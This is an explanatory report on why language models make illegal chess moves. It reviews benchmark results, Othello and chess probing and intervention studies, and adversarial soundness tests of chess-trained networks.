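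This result applies to sequences that grow without limit, but real games end. Seven rounds might well fit into a network with a dozen or more layers. In *Tracking vs. Deciding*, Li and Jiang (2026) trained networks on move lists alone. Their network with 12 layers and 28 million parameters made illegal moves 1.06% of the time, and one with 16 layers and 120 million parameters did so 0.22% of the time. A closely related version of the larger network reached a rating of 2570 in bullet games on Lichess, among the top 1% of players there. Li and Jiang attribute the drop in illegal moves to the larger size, but the larger network also learned from about five times as many games, so the extra data may explain part of the drop.

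Both networks still broke down in some long games. Of 1,000 games that the baseline network played against itself, 63.2% had a point after which severe blunders became much more common. For the final network, the share was 19.5%, and the breakdown typically came at move 31, compared with move 26 for the baseline. Li and Jiang suggest that the networks eventually reach positions unlike most of their training games, and that one bad move then leads to even stranger positions.

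The limit on depth therefore can't explain most of the illegal moves that chat models make. GPT-4o already got positions wrong after five moves, when there is very little to track. Its training rewarded tracking a chess board less than training only on chess would.

### Written reasoning as an external board

A language model can get around the limit by writing out the position after each move. Each position becomes part of its input, so the next update starts from there instead of from the beginning of the game. The model still has a fixed number of layers for each token, but it can write more tokens for a longer game.

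*ChessArena* offers partial evidence from its blindfold mode, where DeepSeek-R1 and Doubao tried to reconstruct the board in their reasoning. This became very difficult in long conversations, especially beyond 90 turns. The reasoning models' illegal moves came in longer conversations than their legal moves. Length made little difference for models without built-in reasoning, which is consistent with the finding that several of them did not try to reconstruct the board. OpenAI's o3 stayed accurate over more turns than DeepSeek-R1 or Doubao.

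When a model writes out the board and updates it move by move, it carries any mistake forward. If each update is right 99% of the time and the model never corrects its errors, the board has a 45% chance of being correct after 80 half-moves. The model can also run out of tokens. The benchmark capped reasoning models at 16,384 tokens per answer, so a model still reconstructing the board at that point would not have given a move.

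Newer models do better on shorter reconstructions. OpenAI's GPT-5 with reasoning scored 97% on the rules section of *ChessQA*. In three of that section's eleven tasks, the model must give the position after up to 15 half-moves. Even if all its errors fell in those three tasks, which is unlikely, GPT-5 would have updated about 89% of the positions correctly. Reasoning raised GPT-5's score on the whole benchmark, which also covers tactics and judgment, from 44.0% to 79.3%.

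Tracking fifteen half-moves from a known position is still much easier than playing a whole game in blindfold mode. The blindfold test positions in *ChessArena* came after an average of 47 turns of conversation. The late-2026 leaderboards don't test blindfold play.

### A 2023 model that played well from a game record

In September 2023 OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a model designed to continue text rather than hold a conversation. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini found that it played surprisingly good chess when he gave it only the start of a game record in standard notation and let it write the next move. The computer scientist Mathieu Acher tested it the same year and estimated its strength at about 1750 Elo, although it made an illegal move in 16% of its games. In his tests the chat models gpt-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 were much less reliable.

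On the Glicko-2 leaderboard, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct is more than 2,100 points ahead of the chat model gpt-3.5-turbo. In 2024 the blogger Dynomight tested a range of newer and older models and found that almost all played terribly, with the striking exception of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct.

Training data is probably part of the explanation. The web holds many game records, and a model that learns to continue them learns to play moves. OpenAI researchers wrote in 2023 that GPT-4's training data had included chess games in this format, restricted to players rated 1800 or higher. The company may have used similar data for other models of the period. But the same data would not explain why chat models were so much worse. They had been trained further to follow instructions, and people asked them for moves in questions, which look nothing like game records.

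Dynomight then had GPT-4o repeat all the moves of the game so far before choosing its next one, and it played much better. The repetition added no new information, but it let the model write its next move as the continuation of a game record it was already writing. It also gave the model more tokens to work with before choosing a move. Dynomight's result doesn't show which of these mattered more.

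The results for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct show that a model's illegal moves can depend heavily on how someone asks for a move. It is less clear whether the model had learned to track the board and chat training then suppressed the skill. *ChessArena* treats Carlini's work as evidence of memorised patterns rather than real reasoning, and *LLM CHESS* adds that Acher's and Dynomight's findings rest on few models and on favourable prompts or fixed game records. A chat model that fails when given only a FEN code may be unable to track a game, or it may have an ability that the prompt fails to draw out.

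### Finding the legal moves when the board is in view

A model given the position in the prompt still has to read it and apply the rules. *ChessArena* tested this with 200 questions. Each gave a board and a square, and the model had to name the piece there and list all its legal moves. Some were trick questions about an empty square or a piece whose side was not to move, so the correct answer was that there were no legal moves.

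| Model | Named the right piece | Listed moves that were legal | Legal moves found |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 98.5% | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.0% | 89.3% | 92.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 98.0% | 87.6% | 87.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 97.0% | 81.8% | 75.3% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 80.5% | 50.7% | 49.3% |

Most of these models could name the piece on a square, but except for o3, they had more trouble with that piece's moves. Toshniwal and colleagues found a similar gap in their small network.

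When the prompt shows the board, models make some of their errors by misreading it. FEN writes runs of empty squares as digits, so a reader has to count to work out which square a piece is on. Wen and colleagues found that GPT-5's wrong answers included knights on the wrong squares and pieces that didn't exist. When they added a plain list of the pieces and their squares to the prompt, models' overall scores improved significantly. The FEN already contained that information, so the gain must have come from making it easier to use.

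*LLM CHESS* tested the effect of removing a model's access to the legal moves. In the normal setup, the model can request the board or a list of legal moves before it plays, but it gets no history of the game. The researchers changed one part of this setup at a time and had two models play 30 games per setting against an opponent that moves at random. A score of 50% means equal numbers of wins and losses.

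| Setting | Grok 3 Mini (low) | o4-mini (low) |
|---|---|---|
| Board and legal moves on request | 61.7% | 73.3% |
| Board on request, no legal moves | 36.7% | 86.7% |
| Board and legal moves already in the prompt | 71.7% | 96.7% |
| Board and legal moves on request, plus previous moves | 75.0% | 76.7% |

When the models weren't given the legal moves, xAI's Grok 3 Mini did much worse, as one would expect if it had trouble finding them itself. OpenAI's o4-mini unexpectedly did better, but with only 30 games per setting, its improvement could easily be chance. Even Grok's decline is near the edge of what chance might produce.

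How a model gets the information also matters, because each request is another chance to break the harness's format and lose the game. Both models did better when the prompt already contained the board and the legal moves, so that they only had to make a move. Removing the option to request legal moves may have helped o4-mini for the same reason. The win rate therefore depends on how well a model uses the harness as well as how well it knows the rules, and the two effects are hard to separate.

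### Choosing among the legal moves

Some of the weak play in *LLM CHESS* comes from poor choices of move. When o3 earned its rating of 758, it could request the board and the legal moves on every turn, so it didn't need to remember the position. Move quality varies widely between models. GPT-4.1-mini blundered on 31.3% of its moves, where a blunder is a move that cuts the player's estimated chance of winning by at least 30 percentage points. At the medium setting, o4-mini blundered on 4.2% of its moves and found the engine's best move 19.5% of the time, against 4.1% for GPT-4.1-mini.

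The contrast is even clearer within one model. On *ChessQA*, GPT-5 with reasoning scored 97% on the rules but only 40% on picking the engine's evaluation of a position from five options, where guessing gives 20%. By late 2025, then, the best reasoning models could read a displayed board and apply the rules quite reliably, and they fell short of strong players mostly in judgment and calculation.

A network can choose good moves in puzzles without being large or able to explain its moves. Tang (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, trained a 25-million-parameter language model only on positions and their best moves. It beat the 3-billion-parameter ChessGPT on 600 checkmate puzzles and the 4-billion-parameter chess model C1-4B on a wider set. High puzzle scores therefore don't require the broad knowledge of chess that the larger models' training was meant to provide. These scores also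 don't measure whether a model can keep track of a position, because each puzzle supplies one.

Li and Jiang tried to improve move choice and board tracking separately. Games between weak players contain poor moves but also many unusual positions. When they trained the smaller network only on games between strong players, its rate of illegal moves rose from 1.06% to 1.82%. It predicted opening moves better but did worse later in the game, and it lost a match to the original. When they kept every game but gave more weight to the stronger players, the larger network tracked the board slightly less well, with illegal moves rising from 0.22% to 0.26%. But its choice of moves improved more, and it beat the unweighted version by 41 wins to 24, with 35 draws.

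Li and Jiang conclude that a network plays only as well as its weaker ability allows. One of their results fits this poorly. A version with much heavier weighting made no illegal moves but played worse than the others, especially in endgames. They attribute this to a return of poor tracking, even though they treat illegal moves as the clear sign of poor tracking. Either the network was losing track of the position in ways that produced legal but bad moves, or something else had gone wrong.

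### Queen, with and without a chess network

*Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, October 2026) describes Queen, a Princeton University system that joins a general language model with 3 billion parameters to a network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine. The Leela network reads a position from FEN and plays at a near-superhuman level even without searching ahead. Extra layers between the two let the language model use the Leela network's internal activity while writing an explanation and a move.

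The language model first had to learn to use that activity. The researchers trained the connecting layers on questions about a position, starting with where the pieces stand and moving on to legal moves, captures and checks. Later questions asked about the position after one to eight further moves. On new questions about the pieces, the system was right 99.97% of the time, both on the current board and after further moves. On new questions about moves and attacks, it was right 98.97% of the time on the current board and 96.07% after further moves. With the Leela network's help, the system was better at updating a position over a few moves than at working out what the pieces could do there.

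The first version that could write full explanations had a rating of 1782 on a scale tied to Lichess. Seven rounds of further training raised it to 2697, close to the median grandmaster's 2730. In each round, the system analysed the positions its candidate moves led to, another language model combined those analyses into one explanation, and the system trained on the result. Stockfish checked the moves throughout.

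The researchers also tested a version without the Leela network. They gave the language model a plain list of the pieces and their squares, with the same information as FEN, and trained it on the same questions. Its rating was 514, compared with 1782 with Leela. The later rating of 2697 is not comparable because they ran this test on the first version, before the seven rounds of improvement. On 1,000 tactical puzzles, the share of first moves that were not mistakes was 9.7%, compared with 73.9% with Leela.

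Both versions saw the whole board, so the difference can't come from keeping the position over a game. Because the Leela network learned to play very well, its internal activity contains information about legal moves, tactics and likely continuations. Removing the network took away help with finding legal moves and choosing among them, and the computation it performs on each position. A plain list of pieces could not make up for this help, at least with the training that the researchers used. They did not report legal-move rates for this version, so it is unclear how much of the loss came from illegal moves and how much from bad ones.

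The 514 rating is also a poor measure of actual strength. Bhaskar and colleagues give C1-4B the same rating and note that it lost all 32 of its games, so 514 is almost certainly the lowest rating the test can give. The weakest opponent was rated 1978, so by the Elo formula even a player rated 1000 would have more than a 90% chance of losing all 32 games.

Keeping the Leela network but skipping the training on questions gave the same rating of 514, and the puzzle score fell even further, to 1.3%. The language model needed both the chess network and practice in using it. Even with both, the first version sometimes recommended illegal moves, so access to a network that encodes the legal moves did not guarantee a legal answer. An encoder trained only to read the board, not to play, would better test how much of Queen's strength comes from reading the position accurately.

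## Board positions found inside the network

The experiments described so far judged models by what they wrote. Researchers can also check whether the numbers a network computes while choosing a move contain the board position. Most of this evidence comes from small networks trained only on game records, and much of it concerns Othello, which has simpler rules than chess. It shows what a network can learn from move lists alone, but it is much weaker evidence about chat models, for which chess was a tiny part of the training text.

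### Reading the board through the notation

Toshniwal and colleagues tested whether their networks tracked the board by giving them a departure square in UCI notation and having them predict the arrival square. If a white bishop is on f1 and the network predicts g1, it has probably lost track of which piece is on f1, since bishops don't move sideways. If it predicts g2 when a white pawn is there, it may have missed the pawn.

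The researchers also trained some networks to output a piece's square. In the training games, they put the piece's letter in front of some moves, chosen at random, such as N before g1f3. They could then add N after the last move of a test game, and the network would output a square for a knight. The earlier moves of the test games had no letters, so the network couldn't copy the answer from them.

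The tests came 51 to 100 half-moves into games the networks had not seen, and left out pawns.

| Training games | Legal arrival square, piece the player moved | Legal arrival square, another movable piece | Right square for a named kind of piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 74.0% | 65.5% | 91.3% |
| 50,000 | 92.9% | 85.8% | 98.2% |
| 200,000 | 97.7% | 91.9% | 100.0% |

The last column comes from the networks trained with piece letters. The one trained on 200,000 games always found the piece but still chose an illegal arrival square in 3.0% of cases. The letters helped most when there were few training games. With 15,000 games, they raised the share of legal arrival squares from 74.0% to 88.4%, even though the test games contained no piece letters.

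Networks also did worse when given less of the game. When the researchers limited a network trained on 50,000 games to the last 50 tokens, or about 25 half-moves, its share of legal answers fell from 92.9% to 86.0%. A piece that last moved before those 25 half-moves doesn't appear in them, so the network may lack the information to locate it. An LSTM, an older kind of network that compresses the whole history into a memory of fixed size, gave legal answers in only 73.8% of cases.

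Each question in these tests covers one piece. The answers also depend on knowledge of the position, the rules and the moves people tend to play, so a wrong answer can have several causes.

### How a linear probe works

A probe is a small classifier that reads a fact from a network's internal activity. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, used probes to read whole chess positions, as follows:

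1. Run the trained network on thousands of games and record its activity at one layer as it predicts each move. In Karvonen's networks, this is a list of 512 numbers.
2. Use an ordinary chess program to find out what really stands on each square. There are 13 possible labels, for an empty square and the twelve kinds of piece (six white and six black).
3. Train one classifier for each of the 64 squares to predict the label from the 512 numbers. The network itself stays unchanged.
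4. Test the classifiers on games that were in neither the network's training data nor the probes'.
5. Repeat the procedure on a network of the same design with random weights.

For square *i*, the probe computes:

```
P_i = softmax(A · W_i)
```

Here *A* is the list of 512 numbers and *W_i* is a 512 × 13 table of weights adjusted during training. Multiplying them gives 13 scores, one per label. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all 13 results.

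The probe is deliberately simple and can only compute weighted sums, so it can't track a game by itself. If it reads the board accurately, the network must already have done most of the computation that turns the move list into a position.

A probe's high score can still be misleading, partly because some squares are easy to guess. Half the board is empty at the start of a game, and White's king rarely reaches the eighth rank. Even a network with random weights also retains some information about the moves it receives, which a probe can use. Researchers can check a probe with a control task, in which they train it on scrambled labels. If the probe predicts these well, it has enough capacity to memorise answers, so its success on the real labels is less informative.

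Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes a scale that takes easy guesses into account. The floor is the score that simple inputs allow without the computation in question, and the ceiling is the best score that the full input allows. The measure is then:

```
share of headroom = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)
```

The maximum possible accuracy for a probe on a board game is 100%, because the move list determines the position. A probe with 90% accuracy closes 80% of the gap between the baseline and that maximum if the baseline is 50%, but none of it if the baseline is 90%.

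### The Othello networks

Othello players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. A legal move traps at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs then change colour, so a move can affect squares other than the one recorded in the move list.

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained Othello-GPT, an eight-layer network, on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Its only input was the names of the squares played. Its most probable next move was illegal in 93.29% of cases before training and 0.01% after. To test whether it had memorised games, the researchers trained another version without any game that opened on C5, one of the four possible first moves. That version's error rate was only 0.02%.

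The researchers then trained probes to tell whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes got at least 20.4% of squares wrong, not much better than the figure of about 27% for an untrained network. With a more powerful probe, a small neural network with a hidden layer, the error rate fell to 1.7%.

The success of the stronger probe was harder to interpret because, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, a nonlinear probe might compute the board itself rather than read it from the network. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the same kind of probe got about 26% of squares wrong on an untrained network.

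Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, got a linear probe to work by changing the labels. They called a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. The probe was right on 99.6% of squares with these labels, compared with about 75% when the discs were labelled black and white. Black discs are "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, so a linear probe for black would have to reverse its weights every turn, but its weights are fixed.

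If a probe fails to find the board position in a network, that is weak evidence that the network doesn't represent it, since the network may represent it in a different form from the one the researcher tested for.

### Why a readable board may go unused

A probe could find a black pawn on d7 in a network's activity even if the network never used that fact to choose its moves. Being able to decode the board is weak evidence that the network tracks it, because a powerful enough decoder could reconstruct a perfect board from the move list alone. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) presents a sceptic's argument that decoding a board from a network is no reason to credit the network with understanding the board, since we wouldn't credit a climate model with understanding jet streams.

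A probe shows only a correlation, so researchers use an intervention to test whether the network uses what the probe reads. They leave the move list unchanged but alter the network's activity so that the probe reads a different board. They then check whether the network predicts moves that are legal on the new board. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) argues that a systematic shift towards the altered board's legal moves is strong evidence that the network uses an internal stand-in for the board.

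Li and colleagues did this by changing one disc at a time, adjusting the network's activity in small steps until the probe indicated the new colour. Then they took the network's *N* most probable moves, where *N* was the number of legal moves on the edited board, and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out. The predictions had an average of 0.12 such errors with the edit, compared with 2.68 when the unedited network's predictions were scored against the altered board.

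The researchers also tested 1,000 altered boards that no legal game can reach. On these boards, the edit cut the average number of errors from 2.59 to 0.06. This is especially strong evidence against memorised sequences as the explanation, because no training game could have led to those boards.

Nanda and colleagues achieved the same effect with one addition at each layer:

```
x' = x + α · p
```

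Here *x* is the network's activity, *p* is the direction that the probe associates with, say, "mine on e6", and α sets the strength of the edit. The average number of errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10. Since simple addition worked as well as the earlier method, the probe's directions probably match how the network stores the board.

Edits to the network's representation of the board usually work best at several layers in a row, since later layers may still use information from before the edit. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) compares the network's activity to scratch paper, on which many layers build up the board and use it at the same time. Editing a single layer of Othello-GPT had some effect, but reliable control required editing more layers.

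### What happens late in an Othello game

Othello-GPT's representation of the board only partly explains its legal moves. Nanda and colleagues looked for the earliest layer at which all 64 squares were readable and the earliest at which the predicted moves were all legal. From about move 30 onwards, the correct moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the complete board, so the network could not have computed them from it. The network may use a shortcut late in the game, because few squares are empty then and more of them are legal moves.

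Yet edits to the board still worked in this part of the game, reducing the average number of errors from 1.988 to 0.112. The network seems to use both the board and simpler cues. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it may contain several mechanisms, or that early layers make a rough prediction and later layers use the board to correct it.

Illegal moves are also most likely late in the game. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found in *From States to Dynamics* that the probability Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves rises during the game, to 7.1% at move 58. The error rate of 0.01% is much lower because it counts only the most probable move, which can still be legal almost every time. A harness that picks moves at random according to the network's probabilities would get many more illegal moves than one that always takes the most probable move.

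Cao and colleagues also trained linear probes to distinguish legal moves from illegal ones, and moves to an occupied square from moves that trap nothing or would be legal only for the opponent. They then tried to detect illegal moves without labelled examples by measuring how far the network's activity shifts from one move to the next. Given one legal and one illegal move, this method ranked the illegal one as more suspicious about 68% of the time, or 75% with a different way of representing the activity, compared with 50% for guessing. This is too unreliable for flagging illegal moves. The researchers leave for later work whether changing this activity would make the network break a rule.

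### A chess network trained on human games

Othello-GPT's clearest results came from random games. A version that Li and colleagues trained on championship games predicted illegal moves 5.17% of the time, and the best nonlinear probe misclassified 9.4% of squares. Because there were only about 140,000 championship games, it was unclear whether the weaker results came from human play or from too little data.

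Karvonen trained two chess networks on 16 million human games from Lichess. One had eight layers and 25 million parameters, and the other had 16 layers and 50 million. Both networks read games in standard notation one character at a time, so Nf3 was three tokens.

| | 8 layers | 16 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Legal moves | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| Score against Stockfish level 0 (about 1300 Elo) | 46% | 64% |
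| Squares the probe read correctly | 99.1% | 99.6% |
| The same probe on an untrained network | 75.0% | 74.7% |

By the tenth turn, each of 100 sampled games no longer matched any game in the training data, so the networks were not simply replaying games. Much of the untrained networks' 75% score comes from empty squares. The probes' F1 score gives a clearer comparison. It is high only if the probes find most of the pieces of a kind and raise few false alarms, and a perfect score is 1. For the opponent's bishops, it was 0.996 on the trained 16-layer network and 0.480 on the untrained one.

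An accuracy of 99.6% per square amounts to about one wrong square in every four boards. If errors were independent, 77% of boards would be entirely correct, but 99.8% of the network's moves were legal. Either the probe missed some of the board information in the network, or many of the errors were on squares that didn't affect whether the chosen move was legal.

Karvonen then deleted pieces from the internal board in 5,000 positions. In each position, he found a piece the network was about to move, such as a pawn on c2, and subtracted the probe's direction for "my pawn on c2" from the network's activity. The move list still implied that the pawn was there. He sampled five moves and checked whether they were legal on the real board and on a board without the pawn.

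| 16-layer network | Legal on the real board | Legal with the piece removed |
|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 99.9% | 40.5% |
| After the edit | 85.4% | 92.0% |

The rise from 40.5% to 92.0% is not conclusive, because the unedited network often moved the deleted piece, and an edit that only made it less likely to do so would also have raised the figure. The fall on the real board is stronger evidence. Since 92.0% of the moves were legal without the piece and only 85.4% were legal with it, at least 6.6% were legal only on the edited board. In Karvonen's example, the queen moves to c2, where the pawn still stands in the real game. Making the network less likely to move the pawn would not explain that move.

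The edits were imprecise. About 8% of the moves were illegal even on the edited board, and deleting one pawn made the other pawns less distinct in the probe's output. Karvonen could raise the share of legal moves to about 98% by choosing the best edit strength separately for each position, but he chose it by checking whether the resulting moves were legal.

The choice of layer also mattered. Editing a single middle layer of the eight-layer network made 85.5% of its moves legal on the altered board, but editing the last layer raised the share only to 42.5%, from 41.0% with no edit. This may help explain an apparent conflict with Balogh and Jelasity, who found that the boards their probes read had little influence on the next move in most of their 24 chess networks. They read those boards from the last layer, where Karvonen's edits also had little effect.

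### An estimate of the players' skill

A network that predicts human moves can do better by estimating how good the players are. Karvonen trained probes to tell whether White was rated below 1550 or above 2050. The probes were right 90.5% of the time on the 16-layer network, compared with 69.3% on an untrained one.

He also subtracted the network's average activity in low-rated games from its average activity in high-rated games to get a direction for skill. Adding this direction to the 16-layer network's activity raised its score against Stockfish from 69.6% to 72.3%, and subtracting it cut the score to 11.9%. More than 98% of the network's moves were still legal after these changes, so it could play far worse without breaking the rules much more often.

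Adding the skill direction had a greater effect in games that began with 20 random moves, raising the network's score from 16.7% to 43.2%. The skill probe had classed 99.4% of these games as played by weak players. Karvonen suggests that the network was continuing them as weak players would, although it could play better. If so, some of its poor play in strange positions comes from imitation rather than a lack of ability. His figures don't show whether the same is true of illegal moves.

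### One board or many local rules

Being able to read and edit the board inside the network does not show how the network computes it. In 2024 Jennifer Lin and three colleagues proposed that Othello-GPT relies on many local rules, each tied to particular squares, rather than a compact, general procedure that applies the rule for trapping discs in the same way everywhere. They could not rule out that it had learned such a procedure as well.

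Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, give an example from that work. One neuron, a single unit of the network, follows roughly this rule:

```
IF   A4 was just played AND B4 is occupied AND C4 is occupied
THEN mark B4, C4 and D4 as belonging to the player who played A4
```

This is often right, because a disc on A4 may have trapped the discs beside it. But if B4 already had a disc of the same colour, the move on A4 traps nothing in that row, and the rule may give C4 to the wrong player. Other rules then have to correct the mistake. On this account, the network gets an accurate board by adding up many rules that are each usually, but not always, right.

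To test how widely such rules apply, Singh and colleagues tried to predict each neuron's activity with a decision tree. Each tree reached its prediction after at most four yes-or-no tests, such as whether a certain square held an opposing disc. For 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5, the tree explained more than 70% of the variation in activity. The network still predicted legal moves accurately when the researchers replaced neurons with their trees, but its accuracy dropped sharply when they removed the neurons.

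A more selective test gave weaker results. Singh and colleagues switched off the neurons that their trees linked to one pattern of discs that makes a move legal. The move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 5.8% of positions with that pattern, but in only 1.5% of positions where a different pattern made the same move legal. The neurons therefore seem to be specific to their patterns. However, the move usually kept at least 1% of its original probability without them, so the network must have other ways to find it. Singh and colleagues acknowledge this, and cite Maar (2025) on mechanisms that carry changes of ownership across turns and do not fit the local-rule description.

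The local rules and the internal board are compatible. Most of the trees' tests depend on who owns which square, and the trees worked about as well when this information came from probes of the network as when it came from the real board. Local rules could therefore fill in the board in the earlier layers, and other local rules could use it to find legal moves in layers 5 and 6. Nanda and colleagues note that eight layers are too few to update a board move by move through a game of up to 60 moves. Applying many simple rules in parallel would be one way around that limit.

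Two papers found structure that one would not expect from local rules alone. Ordinary probes treat "mine on c4" and "mine on f6" as unrelated directions. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) found that these directions share parts, with separate factors for the square and the disc's owner. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks on games with different versions of Othello's rules. A probe trained on one version could edit the board in another almost as well as that version's own probe. The network seems to store the board in a common format across versions of the game, even if it uses local rules to fill in the board.

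The local-rules account still matters for illegal moves because a collection of rules can have gaps for situations that rarely came up in the training games, whereas a general procedure should work equally well in every position. A network with such gaps could represent the board correctly in nearly all ordinary games but incorrectly in a few unusual positions.

### Larger networks and general language models

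Many larger chess networks receive the board position as input, so they can't show whether a network would work out the position from a move list. Two papers use probes to look for chess concepts in networks of this kind. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) examines a strong 270-million-parameter network that reads the position in FEN. *Playing Dumb* (2026) examines Maia-2, which imitates players of different strengths, and compares its activity on the same positions at 11 skill settings.

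*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extends the Othello work to seven kinds of language model, including LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and reports more direct evidence that they can learn the board. The researchers trained these models on Othello games, so the results show what such models can learn from game records, but not what a model learns about chess from ordinary text.

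*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) comes closer, with probes of the general model Qwen2.5-1.5B before and after reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. With scrambled labels, the probes scored 0.50 on average and never more than 0.61, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so they could not do well just by memorising. But the probes test for broad properties such as whose turn it is, which a network could represent without tracking what stands on every square.

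The strongest chess-playing chat models are harder to study in this way because their developers don't release the weights, so outside researchers can't record their internal activity. These models can also keep track of the board in their written reasoning, so they may have little need to rebuild the entire position internally at each move, as Karvonen's networks had to.

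## Legal play in unfamiliar and adversarial games

Tests on ordinary games would seldom reveal gaps in the rules a network has learned, because human games cover only a tiny part of the positions legal play can reach. People bring out their pieces, castle and try not to lose the queen, so similar positions keep coming up. Next-move training on such games also doesn't separate illegal moves from bad ones.

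Researchers avoid this problem by using out-of-distribution games, which are legal games unlike those in the training data. Many consist of random legal moves, so the rules are the same but knowing what people usually play no longer helps. Walker and Lyons checked whether each sequence of moves starting from the first move of a test game also appeared in their ten million training games. They found matches for 17% of the sequences from human games and 1.2% of those from random games.

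### Two routes to one position

A player can make legal moves without keeping track of the board if most moves are legal. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a Connect Four board with seven columns, each with room for 1,000 discs. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

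Chess has milder cases of the same problem. After 1.e4 e5 2.Ke2 Ke7 3.Ke1 Ke8, the pieces stand where they stood after 1.e4 e5, and White has the same legal moves, but both sides have lost the right to castle. This can't affect which moves are legal until White's third move from here, because the knight and bishop must first leave g1 and f1. Testing only the next move therefore can't show whether a player remembers that the kings have moved.

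Vafa and colleagues therefore compare longer continuations. In their first test, they take two sequences that lead to the same state, such as the two move orders that reach the Ruy Lopez. They sample 30 continuations that the network accepts after the first sequence, meaning that it gives every step a probability above 1%, and check that it also accepts them after the second. A single mismatch fails the pair. In the second test, they take sequences that lead to different states and check that the network distinguishes between them on continuations that are legal after only one.

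They did not apply these tests to chess. Their main example was a set of networks trained on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan, where the "position" is the current intersection and the destination. One network, trained on shortest routes, chose a valid turn almost every time, and 97% of its routes were the shortest possible. But it scored 10% on the first test, and on the second it recognised 20% of the continuations that separate two states. When the researchers forced detours by replacing 10% of its turns with the valid turn it had given the lowest probability, only 6% of its journeys remained valid.

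Li and colleagues had trained two versions of Othello-GPT. The version trained on random games scored 98% on the first test, while the version trained on championship games scored zero. The researchers then replaced 1% of the moves with random legal ones. The first version completed 99% of its games legally, and the second completed 66%. At that replacement rate, more than half of 60-move games would have no replaced moves, so the second version must have made an illegal move in roughly three in four of the games that did.

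The first test may be unfair to networks trained on human games. Different kinds of player may prefer different move orders, so a network that predicts people's moves may correctly predict slightly different play after each order. If that difference moves one continuation across the 1% line, the pair fails even if the network represents the board correctly. The test with replaced moves avoids this problem because it checks only whether the network's moves are legal.

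### Soundness and an opponent that looks for errors

Balogh and Jelasity developed a test for chess that needs no probability threshold. They call a network sound if it never produces an illegal move after any legal sequence of moves. In symbols:

```
m(s) ∈ W(s)   for every legal move list s after which the game is not over
```

Here *W(s)* is the set of legal moves after the move list *s*, and *m(s)* is the move the network plays. The definition covers every legal game, however bizarre, and requires the network only to play a legal move, not to identify all of them. The random mover on the Glicko-2 leaderboard is sound in this sense.

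The researchers trained 24 networks with 12 layers and 86 million parameters each, one for every combination of six sets of games and four training methods. Three of the sets contain random games (500,000, 2 million and 10 million). The others contain 500,000 high-quality games, 8 million games in which Stockfish played White, and 16 million human games from Lichess. The four training methods were:

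- ordinary next-token prediction
- training the network to spread its probability evenly over the legal options
- next-token prediction plus a linear probe that learns to read the board at the same time
- even spreading plus the same kind of probe

On test games from the same source as their training data, the networks trained on the largest set of each kind (10 million random games, the Stockfish games and the Lichess games) made legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time, which would count as excellent by the usual measure.

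Each network then played Black in 1,000 games against several artificial opponents. All the opponents made only legal moves. The strongest one had access to the network's probabilities and chose its moves to draw out an illegal reply:

```
White plays the legal move a that maximises
    max P(b | moves so far, a)   over all illegal replies b
```

The opponent tried each of its legal moves, checked the probability of the network's most likely illegal reply, and played the move for which that probability was highest. The opponent succeeded if the network made an illegal move at any point in the game.

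None of the 24 networks was sound. Against most of them, at least one opponent succeeded in nearly every game. The network trained on 10 million random games with next-token prediction made legal moves 99.86% of the time in test games, but the strongest opponent succeeded against it in 97% of games.

The Lichess network trained on next-token prediction did much better at first. The table shows how often each opponent succeeded against it. The familiar openings were the first ten moves of games from its training data, and the random openings were 20, 40 or 60 random legal moves, counting both players' moves.

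| How the opponent chose its moves | Familiar opening | 20 random moves | 40 random moves | 60 random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To draw out an illegal reply | 39% | 67% | 79% | 86% |
| At random | 11% | 24% | 36% | 50% |
| The legal move the network expected least | 7% | 17% | 27% | 37% |
| The legal move the network expected most | 29% | 20% | 24% | 35% |

On test games, 99.85% of this network's moves were legal. If errors were independent, it would make an illegal move in about 6% of games in which it played 40 moves. The strongest opponent induced illegal moves in a much larger share of games, even from familiar openings.

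Balogh and Jelasity suggest that the network looked nearly sound because it kept returning to familiar kinds of position. It had learned to give most of its probability to a few good moves, and in ordinary positions those moves are almost always legal. A random opening removes this advantage. They conclude that the network had not learned the general rules for how moves change the board.

The results also hold when a network doesn't always play its most probable move, and when it has a different design. When the Lichess network picked at random among its four most probable tokens, the strongest opponent's success rate from familiar openings rose from 39% to 65%. The researchers also trained 24 networks with the newer LLaMA design, and the corresponding figure for the Lichess version was 66%.

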